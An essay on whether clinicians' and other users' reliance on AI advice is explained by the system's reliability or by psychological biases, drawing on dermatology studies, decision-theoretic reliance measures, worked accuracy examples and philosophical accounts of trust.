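# Does an AI's reliability explain why people rely on it, or do psychological biases matter in their own right?

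## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A doctor, loan officer or pilot, for example, can follow the software's recommendation or reject it. People can rely on automation too much or too little, and did both long before present-day AI. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Researchers disagree about what drives reliance. Some argue that people rely on a system about as much as its reliability, or their reasonable beliefs about its reliability, would predict. Others argue that biases, personal traits and circumstances raise or lower reliance even when the quality of the advice stays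 the same.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners decided whether to keep or change their diagnoses of possible skin cancers after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their rate of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with it. The dermatologists in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* were less willing to change their minds. When a melanoma classifier was right and they were wrong, they kept their own answer in 54% of cases.

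Each result could reflect either bias or sound judgement. The general practitioners may have deferred to the tool simply because it was a machine, or they may have reasonably assumed that a specialised tool is better at assessing moles than a generalist. The dermatologists may have been proud, or they may have had good reason to trust their own judgement.

### The terms

The *reliability* of the software is how often, and on which cases, its advice is correct. Published figures mostly give the overall rate. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that the model PanDerm, working alone, reached an accuracy of 0.81 on images of seven classes of pigmented lesion, while 41 clinicians went from 0.69 without its help to 0.80 with it. But an overall rate can hide which cases the software gets wrong. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller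 and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but errs in a pattern that a user can learn. Suppose it were right on nine in ten moles on the back and one in ten on the face, with equal numbers of each. A doctor who knew the pattern would find it useful for moles on the back, but one who knew only the overall rate would discard it.

*Perceived reliability* is the doctor's belief about how often the advice is correct. Many doctors have little basis for judging this. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 41% felt they had too little experience with AI to rate its accuracy in supporting skin cancer diagnosis; 44.2% rated it poor or fair and 8.2% good.

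*Trustworthiness* means having the properties that would justify trust in a system. Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and a hospital may reasonably care about privacy and fairness as well. For software that only advises on diagnoses, reliability matters most.

*Trust* is an attitude of the user. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. The doctor is vulnerable because a missed melanoma harms her patient and perhaps her career. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying. Lee and See reject these definitions because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, so defining trust as an intention or behaviour confuses its effects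 with theirs. Some philosophers object to the idea of trusting machines because they think only beings with motives can be objects of trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they are right to. Participants in one experiment found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say, but not "I trust the moon".

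*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an AI's advice. It is hard to observe because, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the rate at which people agree with an AI does not show how its advice influenced them. For *Redefining intelligence*, a researcher visited a dermatologist in a Dutch hospital, who pointed to a mole that was plainly harmless to him and remarked that the algorithm's low risk figure confirmed it. He would presumably have left that mole alone without the algorithm. To see the advice's influence, researchers need cases where it differs from the person's own opinion.

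Reliability, perceived reliability, trust and reliance can each change while the others stay the same. If the clinic begins to see patients unlike those in the software's training data, the software's accuracy may fall. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* notes that such algorithms can be sensitive to such shifts. The doctor may see no difference on her screen, so she keeps the same beliefs about the software and uses it as before. If a colleague tells her about a melanoma that the software missed, she lowers her estimate of its reliability, although the software hasn't changed. Trust can also differ from perceived reliability. In the Australian survey, 24.6% of the dermatologists were willing to trust AI for diagnosing skin cancer, three times the share who rated its accuracy as good.

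Reliance can also change without a change in trust or trustworthiness. The doctor may accept a verdict when her waiting room is full that she would have questioned on a quiet morning, and a hospital rule may require her to act on every alarm, whatever she thinks of the software. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally on advice from either, so their answers about trust would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour.

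*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, to the extent that the user can tell the difference. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting right advice. *Discrimination* is the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, make discrimination part of the definition of appropriate reliance. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system gets good results, but they don't consider her reliance appropriate because she is merely complying.

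This seems too strict for a doctor who can't tell good advice from bad. If the software is more accurate than she is overall, following it every time may be the best she can do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the problem more cleanly. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and it separates two kinds of loss, one from following too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell which recommendations to follow. The 10% figure for the general practitioners could include both. Those who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice, which suggests that at least part of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad.

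### The two accounts

According to the *reliability account*, a system's reliability and people's reasonable beliefs about it explain how far they rely on it. In its strongest form, the account does not require users to be well informed or to agree with one another. A doctor who sees the software miss two melanomas in her first week has reason to doubt it, however good its long-run record. Doctors can also reasonably rely on it to different degrees, because some need advice more than others. PanDerm's help raised accuracy by 17% among clinicians of low competency and by 6% among highly competent ones, so a novice who relies on it more than an expert does may be judging her own position correctly. Even Everett and colleagues, whose emphasis is psychological, call perceived performance a key predictor of trust in AI.

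According to the *psychological account*, biases, traits or circumstances change trust or reliance beyond what reliability explains, though reliability may matter too. On this account, two equally skilled doctors who have the same software and have seen the same record of its successes and failures will still differ in how much they rely on it, depending on their general disposition to trust machines, the look of the screen or the length of the queue outside. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, describe nearly everyone as "imperfectly rational" in using AI, and note that people defer to authority, look to what others are doing, and fall back on the default when a decision is urgent. The two best-known biases proposed in the literature have opposite effects on reliance. *Automation bias* is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available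 information, and *algorithm aversion* is a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

Everett and colleagues also argue that engineers can build a safe and accurate system but cannot program trust into it, because trust depends on what people infer about the system. People form impressions of machines much as they do of strangers, quickly and from few cues, and irrelevant features can mislead them. Observers differ even in their estimates of a system's accuracy.

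Nobody can observe an AI's reliability directly, so even a perfectly rational doctor would have to infer it from cues. Her use of cues therefore supports the psychological account less than it might seem to. It would count against the reliability account if she responded to cues that carry no information about accuracy, or gave informative cues much more or less weight than they deserve.

### What is justified and what people do

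Writers on trust in AI often conflate two claims about reliability. The *necessary-condition claim* is that relying on a system is justified only if the system is reliable, at least in the cases where one relies on it. The *explanatory claim* is that people rely on a system as they do because of how reliable it is.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring a user's trust before and after making the system really better or worse. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If a doctor trusts a system only because it has a handsome interface, her trust would stay the same even if engineers made its predictions worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the software happens to be excellent. A system must therefore be trustworthy for trust in it to be warranted, but people can trust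 it even when it isn't.

Unwarranted trust can be a problem even when the system is good. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* considers a patient who accepts a sound drug recommendation from a trustworthy AI merely because the AI is convenient to use. He benefits this time, but a person who trusts for that reason will probably also trust a dangerous system that is just as convenient.

Evidence of bias bears on whether reliability explains why people rely on AI, but not on whether reliability is necessary for that reliance to be justified. If general practitioners follow wrong advice out of deference to machines, reliability does not fully explain what they do, but they would still be justified in following only a reliable system. Calling their deference a bias also requires a standard from which it departs, and the reliability of the advice is the obvious one. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke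 can therefore hold, without contradiction, that users are prone to bias and that trust should match what AI systems can do. Conversely, an argument that doctors ought to go by the software's accuracy is not evidence that they do.

### From reliability to reliance

Two steps connect the software's actual accuracy to the doctor's decision. She estimates how reliable the software is, and then she decides whether to rely on it. We can call the step from actual to perceived reliability the *belief link*, and the step from perceived reliability to reliance the *action link*.

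Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe a similar chain with one more stage, running from actual trustworthiness to perceived trustworthiness, then trust, then trusting behaviour. Trust is therefore part of the action link, between perceived trustworthiness and behaviour. On their model, the belief link depends on cues, and it can fail because the system offers no relevant cues or because the user overlooks or misuses the cues it offers. Perceived stakes, time pressure and social conformity act later, on the user's behaviour. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, had drawn much the same distinction. Their *appraisal errors* are wrong estimates of what the machine or one's own effort would achieve, while in *action errors* people knowingly choose the option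 with the worse expected outcome. They also allowed for people who do not notice that they have a choice.

In statistics, a *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. If better software leads doctors to rely on it more because they come to believe it is accurate, perceived reliability mediates the effect. A *moderator* is a variable that changes how strong an effect is. If doctors who think the software is highly accurate follow it readily when little is at stake but only hesitantly when a life is, the perceived stakes moderate the effect of belief on reliance.

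The phrase "independent of trustworthiness", common in claims about bias, can refer to the link between actual and perceived reliability or to the link between perceived reliability and reliance. Suppose the software is right in 80% of cases and the doctor, by herself, in 65%. A polished screen might persuade her that the software is right in 95%, so that she stops examining moles carefully. Her reliance is then independent of the software's actual reliability but closely follows her perception of it, and correcting her estimate should correct her behaviour. Alternatively, she might know both figures but keep her own verdict because deferring to a machine in front of a patient embarrasses her. Her reliance then departs from both actual and perceived reliability, and better information about the software would not change her behaviour.

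A gap at either link can arise without bias. A doctor whose first ten cases happened to go well will overrate the software even if she reasons correctly. To tell such bad luck from bias, we need a *Bayesian benchmark*, which is what a user would do if she updated her beliefs by probability theory and chose the action with the best expected result. At the action link, any sound rule for when to follow advice must also allow for how bad the user considers each kind of error. For example, a doctor who would rather remove several harmless moles than miss one melanoma has reason to act on an alarm that she thinks is probably false.

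Behaviour alone seldom shows whether people misjudged an aid's trustworthiness or judged it correctly and still didn't rely on it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for roughly three quarters of a second each, judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, and only then saw an automated aid's verdict. At the end, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether to be scored on their own decisions or the aid's. Of those who had learned from the error counts that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own.

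This looks like a failure at the action link, and it was one if the students believed the counts. But in one of the experiments, 23% of the participants justified rejecting the aid by writing that they trusted it less than themselves. Some may have doubted the counts, which would put the failure at the belief link, while others may have believed the counts and rejected the aid anyway. To distinguish these cases, the experimenters would have had to ask the students how many of the ten trials they expected the aid to get right and how many they expected to get right themselves.

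## The theoretical case for reliability, and its limits

The students who searched for camouflaged soldiers had to compare the aid's chance of being right with their own. Anyone who gets advice from an AI faces the same comparison, usually one case at a time. If all errors are equally bad, a user will make the most correct decisions by following the advice when the AI is more likely to be right than she is, given everything she knows about the case. If some errors are worse than others, she has to compare the expected harm from following the advice with the expected harm from rejecting it.

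The doctor also knows that the software disagrees with her. If the software is right in 80% of cases, the doctor is right in 65%, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question only the software will be right in 28% of cases and only the doctor in 13%. So when they disagree, the software is right about 68% of the time and the doctor about 32%. The disagreement is a reason to doubt both, but it doesn't change which is more likely to be right. Cases where they agree add equally to both scores, so whichever is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree.

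Following the AI on some group of cases changes the user's accuracy by the size of the group times the AI's lead over her in that group:

accuracy with advice = her own accuracy + share of cases where she follows the AI × (AI's accuracy on those cases − her own accuracy on them)

Following an AI can raise a doctor's expected accuracy only if it is more accurate than she is in some group of cases that she can recognise. Relying on it therefore helps only if it is more reliable than she is on the cases where she follows it. She can also reason correctly about when to follow it and still become less accurate. For example, if a vendor has shown her falsified test results, she may reasonably follow software that is less accurate than she is.

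### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right on 60% of moles and a doctor on 75%. Moles on the back make up 30% of the total, and on these the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor only 50%. (On all other moles, the AI is then right about 47% of the time and the doctor about 86%.) If the doctor follows the AI for moles on the back and her own judgement for the rest, her accuracy rises to 75% + 30% × (90% − 50%) = 87%, which is better than either could do alone. An AI can therefore be worth following on some cases even if it is less accurate than its user overall.

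Now suppose she follows the AI equally often, but on moles picked at random. On those moles the AI averages 60%, where she would have averaged 75%, so her overall accuracy falls to 75% + 30% × (60% − 75%) = 70.5%. She would have done better to ignore the AI. Since she relies on it as often as before, the whole drop of 16.5 percentage points comes from poor discrimination.

High overall accuracy is not sufficient either. Suppose a better AI is right on 90% of moles and the doctor on 75%, but on moles under the fingernails, which are a tenth of the total, the AI is right 40% of the time and she is right 80%. She would be right on 90% of all moles if she always followed the AI, but on 94% if she kept her own verdict for those under the fingernails, so the AI's overall accuracy would be a bad reason to follow it there.

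Overall accuracy is enough to decide whether to follow an AI only if the user can't recognise any pattern in its errors. In that case, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, she should always follow the AI if it is better than she is on average and never if it is worse. A doctor who hasn't learned that the 60%-accurate AI is good at moles on the back should therefore ignore it. A colleague with the same software and the same skill who has learned the pattern should follow it on 30% of moles, so the difference in how much they rely on it is not evidence of bias.

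Even excellent advice does not guarantee good decisions, because people may reject it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues divide decisions on yes-or-no questions into four groups, by whether the person adheres to the AI's recommendation or overrides it, and whether doing so is correct. The AI's accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct adherence or wrong overrides, and the final accuracy is the share that are correct adherence or correct overrides. Correct adherence counts toward both, so a person improves on the AI alone, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, exactly when she makes more correct overrides than wrong ones. When the AI is weak, she can do this and still do worse than she would have without it. The doctor who follows the 60% AI at random scores 70.5%, but she would have scored 75% without the advice.

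### Two ways to lose

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues built a method for analysing experiments around this comparison. They were dissatisfied with the common practice of judging each decision by how the advice turned out. In some experiments, people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count the errors in the same experiments, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues agree with Fok and Weld, who had proposed judging the user's strategy by its expected result. By this standard, a doctor whose own judgment has a 50% chance of being right makes no mistake by following advice with a 90% chance, even if the advice proves wrong.

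In their framework, a decision-maker has a human recommendation, which may be her own first opinion, and an AI recommendation, and she must choose one of them. Her *reliance level* is the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when the two differ. Guo and colleagues then compare her actual average score, B, with three others:

- The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who cannot look at individual cases. She always follows the AI or always follows the human, whichever is better on average.
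- The *rational benchmark*, R, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees each case and both recommendations, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the recommendation with the higher expected score.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the best expected score that a rational decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. She ranks the cases by the AI's expected lead and accepts its advice from the top of the list until she has used up her quota.

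R − R₀ is the most anyone could gain from choosing case by case, and two losses are measured as fractions of it. *Reliance loss*, (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), comes from following it on the wrong cases.

For the doctor with the 60% AI, R₀ is 75%, because she is better than the AI on average. If we assume that the mole's position is the only useful clue, R is 87%, so the unit is 12 percentage points. If we also assume that she and the AI disagree equally often about moles on the back and moles elsewhere, different ways of using the AI lead to the following losses, in percentage points before division by the unit.

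| How the doctor uses the AI | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it for moles on the back only | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it for a random 30% of moles | 70.5% | 0 | 16.5 |
| Follows it for a random 50% of moles | 67.5% | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Always follows it | 60% | 27 | 0 |
| Never follows it | 75% | 12 | 0 |

The doctor in the last row, who never follows the AI, has no discrimination loss, yet she may have no idea which of its verdicts are good. If she can't tell, ignoring it is the best she can do. Her accuracy would fall towards 60% if she simply followed the AI more often, even though her reliance loss of 12 points suggests that she relies on it too little. Discrimination loss measures the accuracy lost through bad selection at a given rate of reliance, not the user's ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones. Guo and colleagues concede that, in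 practice, an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

They measure losses in score because relying on the AI too often or too rarely can be harmless. If the AI and the human both do no better than chance, every level of reliance gives the same poor result, so there is no point in criticising someone for being far from the optimal level.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from a law school admission test and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have. But just following it less often would have helped them little,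 because they lost performance mainly by following it on the wrong questions.

The estimated size of that loss depends on how much a perfect reader could have learned from each question. When every case is a different text, a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data is too high, because the simulated decision-maker in effect knows the answers. Guo and colleagues treat this benchmark as an upper bound, and they confirmed their conclusions with a lower one that they calculated by grouping similar cases. Some of the loss attributed to poor discrimination under the upper bound may reflect information that no human could have extracted. Discrimination loss can also arise from the user misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or her own.

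In Lai and Tan's study, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that choosing case by case when to follow it could hardly improve on always following it. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so a change in procedure can reduce one loss without reducing the other. Researchers have also compared radiologists with a Bayesian benchmark.

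### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues use two simpler measures that don't require a model of a rational decision-maker. They have people answer first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice, and they exclude cases where the AI confirms the first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologists who kept their own answer in 54% of the cases where the melanoma classifier could have corrected them had a relative AI reliance of 46%.

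Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was, and they gave no feedback after two practice reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

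People changed their minds at almost the same rate whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, a relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that they also switched in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. This suggests that their high self-reliance mostly reflects a reluctance to change their answers at all. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the rates were 38.9% for right advice and 30.6% for wrong advice. People seem to have told good advice from bad to some extent in that condition, but the evidence for the rise in relative AI reliance, from 29.6% to 38.9%, was borderline (p = 0.05). Signal detection theory offers measures that separate willingness to switch from the ability to tell good advice from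 bad.

It is also doubtful whether the low relative AI reliance was a fault. On these reviews the AI was right half the time, while the participants were right about 55% of the time before seeing its advice. Anyone who couldn't tell its good advice from its bad would have become slightly less accurate by following it. Both measures judge decisions by whether the advice turned out to be right, so they can be evidence of unreasonable behaviour only when compared with what the user could have known at the time.

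Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. If the AI is better than the person on every recognisable kind of case, the person does best by always following it. But that only matches the AI's own accuracy, so by this definition nobody could rely on the AI appropriately. The decision rule more sensibly implies that the person should follow it.

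### How users can know

The rule is hard to follow because users need to know how accurate the AI is and on which cases. Schlicker and colleagues compare the problem to judging a stranger's personality. Nobody can see extraversion itself, so people infer it from signs such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, people similarly infer a system's trustworthiness from cues, and their accuracy depends on the *relevance* and *availability* of the cues and on the user's *detection* and *utilisation* of them. For example, the software might give a confidence score with each verdict. The score is relevant if the software is right more often when the score is high, and available if the doctor can bring it up on her screen. She detects it if she notices it, and utilises it well if she gives it the right weight rather than, for instance, treating 70% as near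 certainty.

Many cues come from other people. A certification body tests the software and issues a label, a hospital buys the software partly because of the label, and a doctor takes the purchase as a sign of quality. Schlicker and colleagues describe this as the propagation of trustworthiness assessments from one person or institution to the next. It lets people benefit from tests they couldn't run themselves. It can also make evidence seem stronger than it is, because the label, the purchase and a colleague's recommendation may all depend on one test on one group of patients.

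Philosophers disagree about whether such indirect evidence can justify reliance. Some hold that we need insight into how an algorithm works before we are justified in believing its outputs. In practice, this often means using a second program to explain the first. But then we need a reason to believe the second program, and using a third to explain it would raise the same question. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) contrasts this view with *computational reliabilism*, which bases justification on the method's record. According to computational reliabilism, we are justified in believing the outputs of a process that produces scientifically valid results more often than not, even if nobody can follow its inner workings.

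Besides test scores, reliabilists consider how far a system embodies sound scientific practice and whether its results have survived scrutiny by other researchers. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a potential treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the finding agreed and advised caution for those patients. The criticism led to a more precise view of when to act on the system's output, without anyone having to examine how the system produced it.

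However, "more often than not" is a weak standard for deciding whether to follow advice. The AI that is right on 60% of moles meets it, yet the doctor's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% if she always follows that AI. A good record justifies her in thinking that the AI's verdicts are usually right, but before acting on one, she also needs to know that the AI is more likely than she is to be right on a case like that one.

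The same distinction helps answer an objection from Durán and Pozzi. If a generally reliable system misses one patient's cancer, the system still qualifies as reliable under reliabilism, but it is unclear whether his doctor may keep relying on it. If the record covers thousands of patients, one more error should hardly change her estimate of the system's overall error rate. But if the error reveals that the system tends to miss a certain kind of tumour, she should stop relying on it for that kind and may keep relying on it for others.

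A harder objection is that doctors and patients often cannot check an AI's record. Durán and Pozzi admit that even researchers are unlikely to have all the relevant indicators of a system's reliability and so may give too much weight to the few they have, a problem they call the "tyranny of the few". A doctor in a clinic has less information than researchers do. If she and the software both judge a mole harmless, she sends the patient home and may never learn that they were wrong. The cases she can check add up slowly. Out of 20 patients, about six will have moles on the back. An AI with 90% accuracy will make two or more errors in about one in nine sets of six cases, and a doctor who saw such a set would observe an accuracy of 67% or less.

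Patients are even worse off, because they may encounter the software only once. Onder, Rudra and colleagues, in *Trust Over Time*, note that trust in medicine has traditionally grown through repeated contact between doctor and patient, and argue that AI changes this pattern.

Reliability is just as important despite this objection. People take medicines without reading the trials, and they are usually justified because competent institutions have read them. But the objection does mean that most reliance on AI will depend on what other people say about it, and that users can be badly wrong about a system through no fault of their own.

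### Whether trust needs something more

Many philosophers would say that a user who knew the system's record perfectly, and relied on the system because of it, still wouldn't trust it. Durán and Pozzi summarize the common view as trust being reliance plus an "extra factor". The difference shows in how we react to failure, since we feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret but only disappointed when a lamp doesn't light.

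Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. On *affective* accounts, it is goodwill, and we trust a friend because we think she cares about us. On *normative* accounts, it is an obligation. Durán and Pozzi cite Hatherley for the idea that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Software has neither goodwill nor obligations. A *rational choice* account would easily cover software, because trust on this account is an estimate of how likely the other party is to do what we expect. Ryan and other critics object that this is only reliance, and Ryan proposes saying "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

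Hatherley writes about medicine, where the distinction matters a good deal. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, he says that patients come to a doctor sick and vulnerable and have to trust another person, and that this trust gives the relationship its special importance.

Others have tried to find a sense in which people can trust an AI. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a doctor trusts a system once she relies on it without monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this distinguishes trust from reliance, since people rely on plenty of things that they don't constantly check. The proposal does draw attention to the time that checking takes, though. A doctor who has found the software right many times may reasonably stop examining each verdict if she could do more good with that time elsewhere. A lack of vigilance therefore isn't always a bias. Nickel holds that a doctor who lets an AI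 answer a clinical question gives it part of her own authority, and that its designers, not the AI, then have a duty to make sure it works properly. Sutrop holds that the only real objects of trust are the people and institutions behind the system.

There is a good case that decision support needs nothing beyond reliability. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of ethics in radiology and oncology, Alvarado argues that AI systems are technologies for producing information, so the only trust they could merit is trust as sources of information. He leaves open whether they merit it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that trust is the wrong basis for the public's relationship with medical AI and that efforts to build on it are ineffective at best. The decision rule also supports this view, since it includes the AI's and the user's chances of being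 right but not goodwill.

Motives can still matter as evidence of reliability. Schemmer and colleagues mention financial advisers who recommend the products that earn them the largest bonus. If a software company earned money from every biopsy, a doctor would have reason to suspect that its product raises too many alarms. Her suspicion would be about how often the alarms are right, so if tests showed that they were right as often as she could want, the company's motives would give her no further reason to ignore them.

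Durán and Pozzi give an example that seems to count against this. In 2016, Wu and Zhang reported a neural network that could identify criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were sound, a judge who sentenced people based on their facial features would violate their rights. The example shows that accuracy isn't enough when the person affected is entitled to a particular kind of reason. But it doesn't show that goodwill is what's missing, because a network that somehow meant well would be no more acceptable in court. The problem doesn't arise in this form when a doctor only wants to know whether a mole is malignant.

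Whatever philosophers decide about the word "trust", some users may respond to software as they would to a person. A doctor might know that a system has been right in thousands of cases, yet feel betrayed when it misses one melanoma and never use it again. She would be reacting to something other than its chance of being right about her next patient.

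## The biases proposed, and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed many biases that could make a doctor abandon a good system or follow a bad one. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke list about a dozen and trace most of them to uncertainty. Doctors who use a new tool or treat a new disease don't know the odds, as they would when betting on a coin, so they can't work out the best choice and use mental shortcuts instead. For example, they may prefer an option with familiar risks to one with unknown risks, or weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

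Kostick-Quenet and Gerke don't claim to know which biases matter most for reliance on AI. They note that some studies find people averse to algorithmic advice while others find that people prefer it, and that physicians often fail to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it comes from people or computers. So when people follow bad advice from software, the fact that it came from software may have little to do with why they follow it. A bias can explain reliance only if we know how it works, whether it acts on the belief link or the action link, and what evidence would count against it.

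### Biases in judging the advice

Algorithm aversion often begins with an error. The user sees the software make a mistake, lowers her estimate of its reliability by more than one mistake justifies, and then overrides its advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people do this even with algorithms that demonstrably outperform human judgement. The bias lowers reliance by distorting the user's belief about how reliable the software is. A loss of confidence after an error isn't enough to show algorithm aversion, because an error is evidence of unreliability. If people lost confidence just as quickly in a human adviser who made the same errors, they would be averse to any adviser who errs, rather than to algorithms in particular.

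Base-rate neglect also acts on the belief link. The *base rate* is how common a condition is before anyone looks at the particular case. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that people overrely on AI because they treat its verdict as the only evidence and forget the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is

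recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where *recall* is the share of real cases that the software flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, and that the software flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so an alarm is right about 16% of the time. A doctor who assumes, before seeing the alarm, that melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely will put the figure at 90%. She will also arrive at 90% if she confuses the chance that a melanoma sets off an alarm with the chance that a flagged mole is a melanoma. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe both mistakes.

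The same doctor will trust the software too little when it calls a mole harmless. It clears 884 moles and is right about 882 of them, or 99.8%, but if she ignores the base rate, she will again put the chance that it's right at 90%. So when a condition is rare, base-rate neglect makes people trust alarms far too much and all-clears slightly too little.

Her behaviour alone would not reveal the mistake, because even a 16% chance of melanoma may be reason enough to remove a mole. Researchers would have to ask her how likely the alarm is to be right, then make melanomas rarer among the cases and ask her again. If her estimate fell as steeply as Bayes' rule requires, she would not be neglecting the base rate. Researchers would also have to know what the software's output means. If it shows a probability that already takes the rarity of melanoma into account, a doctor who adjusts for rarity again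 will count it twice. Mikhaylova and colleagues offer their model as a proposal, not an experimental finding, and include a prototype interface that would do the calculation for the user.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and believe information that fits what one already thinks. A doctor who suspects a melanoma notices the features that support her suspicion, so an AI's diagnosis of melanoma seems better founded to her than a benign one. The bias therefore predicts that people will rely more on advice that agrees with them and less on advice that doesn't.

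Some of this is reasonable. In the earlier example, where the software is right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 65%, the software is right about 88% of the time when they agree and 68% when they disagree. The doctor should therefore have more confidence in advice that matches her own opinion. To show a bias, researchers need to show that people favor advice because of a preference unrelated to its accuracy, or that they respond too strongly to agreement.

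*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people decided whether to end teachers' contracts, with scores from an algorithm as advice. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch name. A teacher's name is no evidence of whether the algorithm scored her correctly, so a reasonable belief about the algorithm's reliability can't explain the difference.

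### Biases in acting on it

A doctor can judge the software correctly and still overrate herself. Suppose she knows the software is right 80% of the time, but believes she is right 85% of the time when the true figure is 65%. She compares the two numbers, as she should, and wrongly keeps her own verdict. Overconfidence in one's own skill lowers reliance through the action link, although it is a mistaken belief. It would explain why students searching for camouflaged soldiers preferred their own decisions to a better aid's, if they misjudged their own scores. If people learned and accepted their true scores but still rejected the advice just as often, overconfidence could not be the reason.

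Overconfidence about one's knowledge of AI can have the opposite effect to overconfidence about the task itself. In a study of 9,000 people by Horowitz and Kahn, which Romeo and Conti review, those with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most were the most balanced. Romeo and Conti attribute the overreliance to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

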